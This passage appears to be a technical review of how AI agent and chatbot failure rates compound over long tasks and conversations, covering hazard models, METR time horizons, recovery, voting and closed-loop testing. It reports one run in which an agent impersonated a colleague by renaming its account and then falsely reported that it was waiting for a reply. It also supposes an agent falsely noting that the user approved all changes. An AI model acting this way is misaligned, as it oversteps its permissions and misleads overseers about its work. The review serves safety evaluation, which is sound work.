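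Each episode is as dangerous at step 51 as it was at the start, but a tester who plots the hazard against the step number might conclude that the agent becomes safer as it works. The mixture also makes extrapolation unreliable. In this example, 7.0% of 10-step episodes fail. Treating a 100-step episode as ten of those in a row predicts that 52% will fail, while the true figure is 19%. Extrapolating from long episodes to short ones underestimates the risk. A developer who tests 100-step episodes, ships a product for 10-step ones and assumes the same constant hazard in every episode would expect 2% to fail, less than a third of the real rate.

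Frank Proschan found this effect in 1963 when he studied failures of air-conditioning systems on a fleet of aircraft. Each plane's failure rate was roughly constant, but the pooled rate fell with time since the last failure. *On ageing properties of lifetime distributions* (2021) restates a general theorem of Barlow, Marshall and Proschan that a mixture of populations with non-increasing failure rates also has a non-increasing failure rate.

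Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, refitted the aircraft data with a model that gives each plane its own multiplier on the failure rate. The multipliers average 1 and have an estimated variance of 0.11. Under this model, if a plane has no failures in the time an average plane has three, its expected failure rate is about a quarter below the fleet's average. Lindqvist also found that failure rates rose slightly as the planes aged (p = 0.022), so the pooled curve was falling even though the individual planes were, if anything, becoming less reliable.

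### Failures that can be undone

The hazard product gives the probability of at least one failure. That is the right quantity when a failure can't be undone, as when an agent emails a customer's records to a stranger. But a coding agent that introduces a bug at step 40 and fixes it at step 60 may still deliver a working program, and the user cares about the state of the program at the end, not whether the agent ever made a mistake.

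Wang and colleagues use a three-state model to illustrate how recovery affects failure over a long run. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error. While the error remains, the run has a 5% chance per step of failing irreversibly and a probability r of recovering. Without recovery (r = 0), about 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure for 100 steps. With r = 25%, about 60% do. These numbers are illustrative and were not measured on a real agent.

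With or without recovery, the independent-step formula predicts that 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 95% of runs make at least one error when the error rate is 3% per step. That is close to the share of runs that fail for good without recovery, about 89%, but far above the share that do with recovery, about 36%. The formula gives a good estimate with recovery if it uses the rate of irreversible failure instead of the error rate. With r = 25%, that rate settles at about 0.46% per step, which gives 37% over 100 steps.

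Whether a failure is reversible depends on how the guarantee defines failure. *TAF-MED* counts a conversation as unsafe if any response in it is unsafe, so a dangerous dose counts even if the model corrects it one turn later. Every failure is then irreversible, and the hazard product applies directly. In a coding benchmark that runs its tests only on the finished program, earlier errors are reversible.

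### LeCun's argument about tokens

The best-known use of the formula treats each token as a step. Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, let e be the probability that any token takes the model "outside of the set of correct answers". An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. LeCun concluded that language models that write one token after another are doomed, and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

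Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and notes that the argument assumes a constant per-token error rate e, independent errors and no recovery. At an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of a fully correct text halves about every 70 tokens, and at 0.1% about every 700. LeCun has been open about assuming independence. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a slide that says "assuming independence of errors", and Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recalls that LeCun called it a strong assumption in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. But the formula only needs the chance of an error at each token, given no earlier errors, to be constant, so the argument depends on the other two assumptions, that e stays constant and that the model can't recover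 from errors.

The argument that these models don't recover from their mistakes is based on how they learn. According to a user's summary in *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a forum post that disputes the argument, the model learned to continue text that people wrote, but when it generates an answer it continues text that it partly wrote itself. In the summary's example, a model writing chess commentary may say that the queen was captured when it wasn't. Chess books don't make that mistake, so the model is now continuing text unlike what it learned from. It goes on as if the capture had happened and drifts further. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) compares this to a self-driving car that learned by imitation and slowly drifts off the road.

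*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) credits the writer Gwern with one reply under that post, which is that models that reason in writing do recover. They can reach a wrong answer, notice it and correct it, so the chance of a wrong final answer can fall as the text gets longer. The objector then raised a second problem. If the model's token probabilities differ at all from those of human writing, the probability that a human would have written the model's text shrinks exponentially relative to typical human text of the same length. That is true, but as the post's author replied, an improbable text need not be incoherent or false. The same calculation would make one novelist's book exponentially improbable as the work of another.

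Much of this dispute comes from an unstated choice of what counts as a failure. As a response gets longer, the chance that it contains at least one wrong token can only rise, but the chance that its final answer is wrong can fall. LeCun's definition of e is between these two. If the set of correct answers includes those that contain a slip and its correction, e covers only errors that no continuation could repair. Recovery is then impossible by definition and the hazard product is exact, but e may be far smaller than the rate of ordinary slips.

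Two formal versions of the argument assume that later tokens cannot repair an error. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) assumes there is only one correct response, so one wrong token makes the whole response wrong. This fits copying a long serial number, but not writing an essay. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures the distance between the model's text and a reference text, and assumes that adding tokens never reduces it.

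That leaves the constant e. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that only a few "key" tokens, perhaps 9% of a text, depend on distant context and are hard to get right, while the error rate on the rest shrinks towards zero as context builds up. They replace (1 − e)ⁿ with

(1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where k is the number of key tokens and e_key and e_non are the error rates on key tokens and on the others. With a 1% error rate on key tokens and none elsewhere, a 1,000-token text with 90 key tokens is correct 40% of the time. The simple formula with e = 1% gives 0.004%.

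How much this helps long texts depends on how k, the number of key tokens, grows. If key tokens stay at 9% of the text, a 10,000-token text has 900 of them and is correct about 0.01% of the time. The decay is still exponential, only eleven times slower. Arbuzov and colleagues' argument requires k to grow more slowly than the text, which they offer as a hypothesis. But they describe the 9% share they measured as stable, which would make k grow in proportion to the text's length. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. They also cite the success of majority voting over several sampled answers as evidence against the simple formula, but voting can succeed under that formula too. If 37% of attempts reach the right answer and the other 63% are spread over many wrong ones, the right answer can win the vote.

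As long as no single step is certain to fail, the hazard product gives a nonzero chance of staying correct indefinitely only if the hazards over an endless text add up to a finite total. The total is infinite if the hazard levels off at any value above zero. It is also infinite if the hazard shrinks in proportion to 1/t, although correctness then declines much more slowly than an exponential. LeCun's conclusion about unlimited length therefore doesn't require a constant e. At any particular length, though, the chance of staying correct depends on how large the hazards are, and the formula sets no minimum for them. The simple formula can also be too optimistic. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on long repetitive tasks stays nearly perfect and then collapses faster than an exponential, because early errors raise the rate of later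 ones.

LeCun's 2024 slides listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things these models are not good for. According to Brown University (2026), he still regarded the approach as essentially a dead end in April 2026. In October, however, the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026) reported a talk in Seoul in which LeCun said that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but are weak at dealing with the physical world, most of which is much harder to predict than language. That objection concerns what the model has to predict, not the length of its output.

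## Do real agents' failures add up as the simple formula predicts?

If every step has the same chance of a first failure, an agent's success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer. Since 2025 several researchers have compared this prediction with real agent runs, and their results seem to conflict. Some found that this per-step chance falls as tasks get longer, while others found that agents get worse as a run goes on.

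Much of the argument rests on data from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR gave agents 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and recorded how long people took on them. For each model, it fits a curve of success rate against human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at 59 minutes, and horizons were doubling about every seven months. These horizons are measured in the time a person would need, not in the agent's steps or running time.

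### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed in May of that year that an agent has a constant hazard per human-minute. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive isotope. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so a model that completes half of its one-hour tasks completes a quarter of its two-hour ones. The horizon for any other success rate p is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is about a third of h, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it, and the 99.9% horizon is 1/693.

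For Claude 3.7 Sonnet this gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. Ord judged that his one-parameter curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve, though he ran no formal test. He took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

People didn't follow the formula. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Under a constant hazard, that implies about 6% success at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord thought people might be better than agents at correcting their errors. He also noted that METR had pooled people of different ability, which makes the hazard seem to fall even if each person's is constant, as with the aircraft in the previous section. In a footnote, he added that the agents' curves could contain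 the same effect, because some tasks are harder per minute than others.

### A falling hazard

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the time scale and k, the shape parameter, sets how the hazard changes with time. The hazard is proportional to t^(k−1). At k = 1 it is constant and the curve is Ord's. Above 1 it rises, as it does for a machine that wears out, and below 1 it falls. At k = 0.6, an agent that has got ten times further into its work has a 60% lower hazard, and doubling the length of a task takes a 50% success rate down to 35% instead of 25%.

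Hamilton's estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for the models, compared with 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a second parameter always improves the fit, but k was significantly below 1 for every model. Newer models had longer horizons without any clear change in k.

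At a fixed 50% horizon, a lower k means more success on long tasks and less on short ones. The table shows this for an imaginary model with a 50% horizon of one hour. The last column is METR's own curve, the log-logistic,

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

with the slope β set to 1, which is close to what Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons imply.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 1 |
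|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3 hours | 4.1 hours | 4 hours |
| 50% | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 36 seconds |

### Why two good fits differ by a factor of 20

According to Ord, the log-logistic fits METR's data slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long. With the round numbers in the table, the log-logistic's horizon is 12 times the Weibull's, and lowering k to 0.55 raises the ratio to 22.

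For tasks between 15 minutes and four hours, the last two curves in the table never differ by more than about 6 percentage points, so noisy data can't easily distinguish them. Their hazards differ most at the start of a task, which affects their predictions for very short tasks. The log-logistic hazard with β = 1 starts at 1.7% per human-minute and then falls. The Weibull hazard grows without limit as t approaches zero whenever k is below 1. In the example it is 3.6% per minute at the one-minute mark and 18% per minute at one second. On a 36-second task the log-logistic gives 99% success and the Weibull 95.7%.

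That is a small difference in success rate but a large one in horizon, because the Weibull agent reaches 99% only on tasks a twelfth as long. If horizons keep doubling every seven months and the curves keep their shapes, the 99% horizon will reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does under the log-logistic, and about six years after under the Weibull. Telling a 1% failure rate from a 4% one takes a few hundred independent tasks of the relevant length, and METR's original suite had only 170 tasks.

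Ord finds the Weibull slightly more plausible, but thinks the bigger lesson is that nobody knows which curve is right. This problem gets worse as a guarantee requires a higher success rate. At 99.9% success the two curves in the table differ 54-fold, so a developer who wants fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 episodes can't establish that by extending a curve fitted around 50% success, and has to test at the length in question.

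### Evidence that agents get worse

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks they had written in four lengths, which would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. The average success rate was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones. They concluded that for most models reliability falls faster than the independent-step formula predicts, because an agent that has made one mistake tends to persist in it. In their main example, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. If a long task is four short ones in a row, the formula predicts that the model would complete 0.758⁴ = 33.0% of long tasks, but it completed 22.2%.

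The comparison depends heavily on the factor of four and the choice of model. By the same calculation, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the formula predicts. The factor should also be at least six in human time, because short tasks take at most 5 minutes and long ones at least 30. Six short tasks in a row would give Qwen3 30B a success rate of 19%, below what it achieved on long tasks. Very long tasks take at least 24 times as long as short ones, so DeepSeek V3's short-task success rate of 92.9% predicts at most 17% on them, but it completed 79.8%. Counted in human time, these results fit a falling hazard much better than a rising one.

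The time a task takes a person may be a poor measure of its length for an agent, though. Khanal and colleagues found that agents needed only 4 to 8 tool calls for document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes, but 15 to 25 for software tasks that take a person equally long. On a score that gives partial credit, the models dropped from 0.90 to 0.44 between short and very long software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 between short and very long document tasks.

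*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, September 2026) counted steps instead, in 10,664 runs of nine models on four artificial tasks, such as tracking account balances through a series of operations. Average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third, which Mittal describes as a rising hazard. But the hazard is the chance that a run with no failures so far fails at the next step. These averages also include the steps after the first failure, so they can fall even when the hazard is constant. If a 30-step run has a constant 2% hazard and the agent never repairs an error, the share of steps with a correct state is 90% in the first third and 60% in the last.

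Mittal's other results are more informative because they compare the same kind of task at different lengths. An exponential curve fit the success rates best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, so the simple formula did rather well. In the other eight, models were nearly perfect up to some length and then collapsed. Success rates fell most sharply in a task where the agent follows a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of 8-link chains. A constant hazard would imply 76% for 16-link chains, but it completed only 13%. This is consistent with a rising hazard, although the samples seem small. All the rates for this task are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs each, and one weaker model did better on 16 links (33%) than on 4 (7%).

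Mittal also projects the average per-step reliability, 0.61, onto longer tasks and gets 42% success at 8 steps and 24% at 100. The formula gives 2% at 8 steps. Mittal's figures make sense only as an average over many separate curves, some almost flat, and such an average does not describe any one agent.

### Accuracy after the first mistake

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separated new errors from inherited ones. At each turn, a model looked up a word's number in a dictionary in the prompt and added it to a running total. A step counted as correct if the model updated the total correctly, even if the total was already wrong. Most models were almost perfect at the first turn, but accuracy per turn then declined. Even for the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50%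 within 15 turns.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. With a history of correct answers, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone did some harm. Models with over 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. Wrong answers in the history lowered accuracy at turn 100 for all of these models, and more wrong answers lowered it further. They call this effect self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reason in writing before each answer did not show it.

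Self-conditioning makes recovery harder, but it can't raise the hazard, because the history contains no errors before the first failure. In these experiments, only length can raise the hazard, and its effect shrank as models grew.

Written reasoning made a large difference to the error rate per step. When Sinha and colleagues asked for many steps in a single response, GPT-5 kept at least 80% accuracy up to 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet up to 432. If the error rate is constant and errors are never repaired, those lengths correspond to about 1 error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and 1 in 1,900 for Claude. Both models are more than a year old, and keeping a running total is far simpler than an agent's work, so these rates should not be carried over to other tasks.

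### Comparing tasks and following runs

Hamilton's curve compares different tasks, each with its own completion time for humans, while Mittal and Sinha and colleagues follow the steps inside a run. The hazard can therefore fall across tasks and still rise within a run.

Suppose a suite has three kinds of task, and the hazard rises with time in each (a Weibull with k = 1.5). A fifth of the tasks are hard, with a time scale s of 10 minutes; two fifths are medium, with s = 100 minutes; and two fifths are easy, with s = 1,000 minutes. The mix is the same at every task length. The agent completes 94% of 5-minute tasks, 74% of 30-minute tasks, 49% of two-hour tasks and 29% of eight-hour tasks. The average hazard falls from 1.3% per minute over five minutes to 0.26% over eight hours, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy kind.

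*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this formally. If tasks differ in difficulty by a multiplier on the hazard, a Weibull shape of 0.6 fitted across tasks is only a lower limit on the shape within each task, which could even be above 1. In a simulation where each task had a constant hazard but the rates differed between tasks, the fitted shape was 0.532, lower than Hamilton's typical value for the models. Hamilton's result therefore can't show that an agent becomes safer as it works on a task.

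Running each task more than once can separate differences in difficulty between tasks from changes in the hazard within a task. In Zhao's model, the agent succeeds on a task of difficulty Z with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k). Two independent runs both succeed with probability exp(−2Z(t/s)^k), which equals the chance of succeeding once on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. The gap between the curves for one success and two successes therefore gives k. For example, suppose an agent solves half of its one-hour tasks on a single attempt, and its success rate follows a log-logistic curve with β = 0.8. It would succeed on both of two attempts for 33% of those tasks if k is 0.8, 36% if the hazard is constant, and 43% if k is 2. When repeated runs agree more often, the tasks must differ more from each other. Those differences flatten the curve across tasks, so each task's own hazard has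 to be steeper to produce the curve METR observed.

Repeated runs in METR's data often agree. Zhao cites a count by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, against about 60% if runs were independent. Zhao then estimated k for each model. The confidence interval did not lie entirely in the range of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, the interval lay entirely in the range of a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches to remove the effect of faults shared within a batch. The second release gave weaker results. Three of the five strong models that allowed the comparison between batches showed a rising hazard, and none of ten models did when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed people on.

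Zhao's method relies on several assumptions that METR's data can't verify. One is that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length. Another is that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one, which the data can't test because no task appears at two lengths. Without that second assumption, a k above 1 might mean only that doubling the human time more than doubles the difficulty for an agent. The claim that the hazard falls during a task has lost its main support, but the evidence that it rises is still weak.

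Running one task repeatedly at several lengths would give better evidence. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) took a step in this direction by lengthening tasks, either inserting steps that no agent can skip or joining several tasks into one. Across more than 3,100 runs with GPT-5 variants and Claude models, planning errors and forgotten constraints made up a growing share of the failures as tasks got longer. Step counts were not comparable across domains, however. An agent that moves objects may fail a task with three consecutive steps, while a web agent easily handles that many.

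*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reviews 1,547 papers on long tasks and lists two related open problems. We don't know whether any general theory can predict reliability over long tasks, or how much of that reliability comes from the model and how much from the surrounding software that runs the tools, stores notes and retries after errors. Two teams that use the same model with different software may measure different hazards.

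### Recovery and checks at every step

The three-state model in the previous section used invented rates to show how much recovery could matter. Wang and colleagues, who built it, also had a Claude model annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The first error that led to the failure typically entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, such as a search result that didn't match the agent's belief, but in most of these cases no agent acted on it. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of the runs. The systems responded in 34 runs, usually with a new plan or a retry, but never fully removed the error. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, because in most others the fault lay in a plan or task description that the agent would have followed again.

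These figures can't give the recovery rate for the model because the sample contains only failed runs, which leaves out every run in which an agent repaired its mistake and finished correctly. They do show what happens when recovery fails. The agent changes its next action but keeps the false belief behind it.

Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short ones, and estimate that this could lift Qwen3 30B's success rate from 34.3% on very long tasks towards the 75.8% it achieves on short ones. Splitting alone can't produce that gain. If a task needs all four of its pieces and each succeeds 75.8% of the time, the whole task succeeds 33% of the time. The gain has to come from checking each piece and redoing the ones that fail.

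In late 2025 Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how far this can go. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without one mistake. It gives each move to a fresh call of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, which sees only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system samples answers for that move until one of them leads every other by d votes. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are identical (the worst case), the vote picks the right answer with probability

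1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d).

With one wrong answer in 1,000 and a required lead of three votes, voting picks the wrong move about once in a billion moves, and the whole puzzle is solved correctly 99.9% of the time. A required lead of two votes would lower that to 35%, and without voting the chance is effectively zero. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs few extra votes.

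MAKER is consistent with the simple formula, because the per-step failure rate still compounds but voting makes it tiny. The method worked because the researchers supplied the strategy, a correct answer was by far the most likely at each move, and separate samples rarely made the same mistake. To reduce shared mistakes, Meyerson and colleagues threw away answers that were very long or badly formatted, since their errors tended to be correlated. One move still took 18 rounds of voting. Sinha and colleagues got only marginal gains from majority voting on their running totals.

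The design also makes a single step a valid sampling unit. Because each call receives only the position and the last move, the researchers could draw 10,000 moves at random, test them separately, and use the result to plan the full run. In an ordinary agent episode, each step depends on the ones before it, so a tester can't sample steps this way.

### From failed tasks to safety failures

Nearly all of these studies count a failure when the agent doesn't complete the task, which is different from a safety failure. As Wang and colleagues point out, an unauthorised disclosure is a safety failure whatever the agent's final answer. Their own data contain almost no failures of this kind, because in 92 of the 95 runs no action touched a shared or outside system.

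They describe one run in a simulated company, from another research group's data, in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported that it was waiting for a reply for the remaining 81 turns. Only two of the run's 98 agent actions changed anything outside the agent. METR's method would count the run as one failed task. A safety evaluator would care about the renamed account, and the number of steps would be a poor measure of how often the agent had a chance to do damage.

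The fitted values of k shouldn't be applied to such events. They come from tasks that agents fail 10% to 90% of the time, whereas a rare harmful action may depend on whether a run contains a particular temptation and have little to do with the run's length. The warning about mixtures still applies, probably more strongly, since a few kinds of episode may cause most of the harm. The step-level vote is also of doubtful use here, because it selects the most common answer. This removes occasional slips but reinforces a harmful action that the model usually chooses.

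Researchers can estimate hazards for behaviors other than task failure. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) models the step at which an agent first makes a claim that ends its episode, with a limit of 20 steps. Its regression gives each step its own baseline hazard and treats agents that never make the claim as censored, meaning they had not made it by the end of observation. The same method would work for a first attempt to bypass a restriction.

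Real episodes can end in several ways, and *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) argues for modelling these endings as events that compete at each step. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance per step of a harmful action and a 2% chance of getting stuck, which ends the episode. Over 100 steps, 4.2% of episodes contain a harmful action. If a better model never gets stuck but has the same chance of a harmful action per step, the figure rises to 9.5%, because the agent runs for longer. Improving task reliability can therefore more than double the rate of safety failures per episode while the rate per step stays the same. Estimating both chances requires a record of every attempt and how it ended, which few sources keep.

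## Why can a per-prompt rate be right and the conversation still unsafe?

A tester can measure a per-prompt failure rate accurately and still badly underestimate how many conversations go wrong. One cause is that the model's outputs feed back into its context, so its input at turn 50 depends on what it wrote in the previous 49 turns, whereas the per-prompt rate is measured on inputs the model did not influence. The other cause is that harm can be spread across turns, as when several acceptable answers together provide something the model should have withheld.

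### Open loop and closed loop

A test is open loop if the tester fixes the inputs in advance, and closed loop if the model's outputs help determine its next inputs. To test a chatbot in open loop, the tester takes recorded conversations, cuts each one off at some turn and asks the model for the next reply. A person or another model wrote the earlier replies, whereas in closed loop the tested model wrote them.

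Some multi-turn tests replace only the model's side of a recorded conversation. *Context-Driven Incremental Compression for Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation* (2026) reports what it calls a closed-loop evaluation, in which the context holds the model's own earlier replies but the user's messages still come from the recording. Scores fell only slightly compared with using the recorded replies. But a recorded user can't object to a bad answer, and may respond to something the model never wrote.

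| Test | Model's earlier replies | User's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop | Recorded | Recorded |
| Half-closed loop | The tested model's own | Recorded |
| Closed loop | The tested model's own | Written in response, by a person or a simulated user |

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) gives a small example of feedback. Under one very detailed prompt, a model acting as controller answered "Roger" three times in a row and missed a required instruction to end radar service and hand the aircraft over. When the researchers restored the real controller's earlier transmissions to the context, the model gave the instruction correctly. Each "Roger" had made the next one more likely, and an open-loop test would have missed this because it uses the real controller's transmissions as context.

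Recorded contexts can also make a model look worse than it is. Real controllers give wind and altimeter readings without being asked, and a model that had just read such transmissions did the same but invented the values. An open-loop rate can therefore be too high or too low for the model's own conversations.

### A two-state example

Suppose an agent's context is either ordinary or drifted. At each step in an ordinary context, the agent has a 0.1% chance of failing and a 1% chance of doing something that looks harmless but causes the context to drift, such as writing in its notes that the user has approved all changes. In a drifted context, it has a 5% chance of failing at each step, and the context never becomes ordinary again.

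A tester who uses contexts recorded from careful human operators sees only ordinary contexts. The measured failure rate of 0.1% per step is correct for those contexts. Assuming that steps fail independently, the tester then predicts that 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5% of 100-step episodes will fail.

In closed loop, an episode can finish without a failure in two ways. It can stay in the ordinary state throughout, which has probability 0.989¹⁰⁰ = 33.1%, because each step avoids both failure and drift 98.9% of the time. Or it can drift at some step k and then get through the remaining 100 − k steps at 95% each. Adding up over all values of k gives

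sum of 0.989^(k−1) × 0.01 × 0.95^(100−k) = 0.01 × (0.989¹⁰⁰ − 0.95¹⁰⁰)/(0.989 − 0.95) = 8.3%.

Overall, 58.6% of episodes fail, about six times the static prediction. Of all episodes, 6.1% fail in an ordinary context and 52.5% fail after drifting. The chance of failing at a given step, among episodes that have not yet failed, rises from 0.1% at the first step to about 1% at step 50.

Testing more recorded prompts doesn't help, because it only narrows the error bar around 0.1%. Including a few drifted contexts helps only a little. If 1 in 100 recorded contexts is drifted, the measured rate is 0.149% and the prediction rises to 13.9%. In the agent's own runs, up to the first failure, about 15% of steps take place in a drifted context and the average failure rate is 0.82% per step. With that rate, the independent-step formula gives 56%, which is close to the true value. Most of the error therefore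 comes from the choice of contexts rather than the formula.

Short closed-loop tests also miss much of the problem. Over 10 steps, 2.9% of episodes fail, and treating a 100-step episode as ten of these in a row predicts a 25% failure rate.

The example assumes that drift is permanent. If a drifted context had a 20% chance of returning to normal at each step, about 25% of episodes would fail, still well above 9.5%. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) models this persistence in conversations as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. It found the strongest carry-over for refusals and the weakest for hallucinations, and the effect disappeared when the conversation was incoherent. How long drift lasts probably depends a good deal on the behavior.

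Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, fitted a similar chain to 357 runs of a Claude Sonnet agent on 40 simulated tasks. Their states record the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. They sort these states into five risk levels, the last of which is a violation. From the "mild" level, the agent had a 13% chance of committing a violation at the next step. Of the 357 runs, 171 ended without a violation. The paper's conclusion that every unsupervised agent will eventually commit one follows from a chain that has no state for finishing the task.

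### Errors that grow with the square of the length

Robotics researchers met the feedback problem long before chatbots were common. In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert, such as a human driver, from recordings of the expert's actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this breaks the usual assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution, because the program's actions influence its later inputs. Suppose the program chooses differently from the expert with probability ε, on average, in the situations that the expert meets. If a task has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, then

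program's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε.

The program has T chances to make a mistake, each with probability ε, and one mistake can spoil up to T steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the extra loss would be at most Tε.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) confirms that in some problems the expected number of mistakes grows quadratically with the length of the sequence. It cites a sequence-prediction example with an exact formula for this number. With a 0.1% error rate on correct histories, the formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 predictions and 17.7 in 200. If earlier mistakes didn't affect later predictions, the expected numbers would be 0.1 and 0.2.

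The square applies to the total cost, and the chance of at least one mistake grows more slowly. Until the program first departs from the expert's behavior, it is in situations the expert would have reached, so the chance of any departure in T steps is at most Tε. In the two-state example, the failure rate was six times the static prediction because the tester counted only failures. Steps that moved the context to the drifted state were also departures from the recorded behavior, and the tester didn't count them. Counting both kinds of departure, the rate is 1.1% per step and the formula gives 67%, above the true 59%.

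A tester can count every time a robot with ten possible actions departs from the expert's choice. But a chatbot's answer nearly always differs in wording from the recorded one, and it is hard to know which differences will matter 30 turns later.

Ross and colleagues propose a training method called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). The program acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the program reached, and the program retrains on all the data collected so far. If it then errs at rate ε in the situations it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With T = 100, ε = 0.1% and u = 5, the limit is 0.5, compared with 10 under the quadratic bound.

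DAgger needs an expert who can answer questions about strange situations, and a type of program that can reach a low error rate ε in them. The program's mistakes must also be ones an expert could recover from within a few steps. After an irreversible mistake, u, the most extra error that one mistake can lead to, can be as large as T, the number of steps, and the bound on total extra error is then T²ε again.

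A more recent result removes the dependence on length altogether, under different conditions. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* restates a theorem that Dylan Foster and others proved in 2024. A learner picks the model that gives the highest probability to n complete demonstrations, out of N candidate models. If one of the candidates matches the demonstrator exactly, then with probability 1 − δ

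(distance between learner and demonstrator)² ≤ 2 ln(N/δ)/n,

where the distance (the Hellinger distance) compares their probabilities for whole sequences. Any quality score between 0 and 1 for a whole sequence then differs, on average, by no more than the distance. With a million candidates, 100,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, the learner scores within about 2 points out of 100 of the demonstrator, whether the sequences have ten steps or ten thousand.

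The newer result doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell's, because it starts from the number of complete demonstrations and a training method that scores whole sequences, while theirs starts from an error rate per step. A tester who has only a per-prompt failure rate has the same kind of information that Ross and Bagnell's result starts from.

The newer theorem also fails if no candidate matches the demonstrator. The same paper shows that the squared distance can then grow in proportion to length until it reaches its maximum, even if a very close candidate exists. Better methods exist in principle, but any objective that adds up errors token by token has this weakness. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that a learner that can't copy the expert everywhere must make some mistakes and needs to interact with its environment. Recordings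 of an expert don't show what happens after mistakes the expert never made.

A model of limited size that learns from all the text on the internet probably can't match its source exactly. Even an exact match would not make the model safe, since people write harmful things. Neither theorem gives a developer a failure rate for a finished chatbot.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, carry the quadratic bound over to conversations. If two models' replies differ by εᵢ at turn i (averaged over the first model's histories, with turns numbered from 0), their total scores over H turns differ by at most

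(largest score per turn) × the sum of (H − i)εᵢ.

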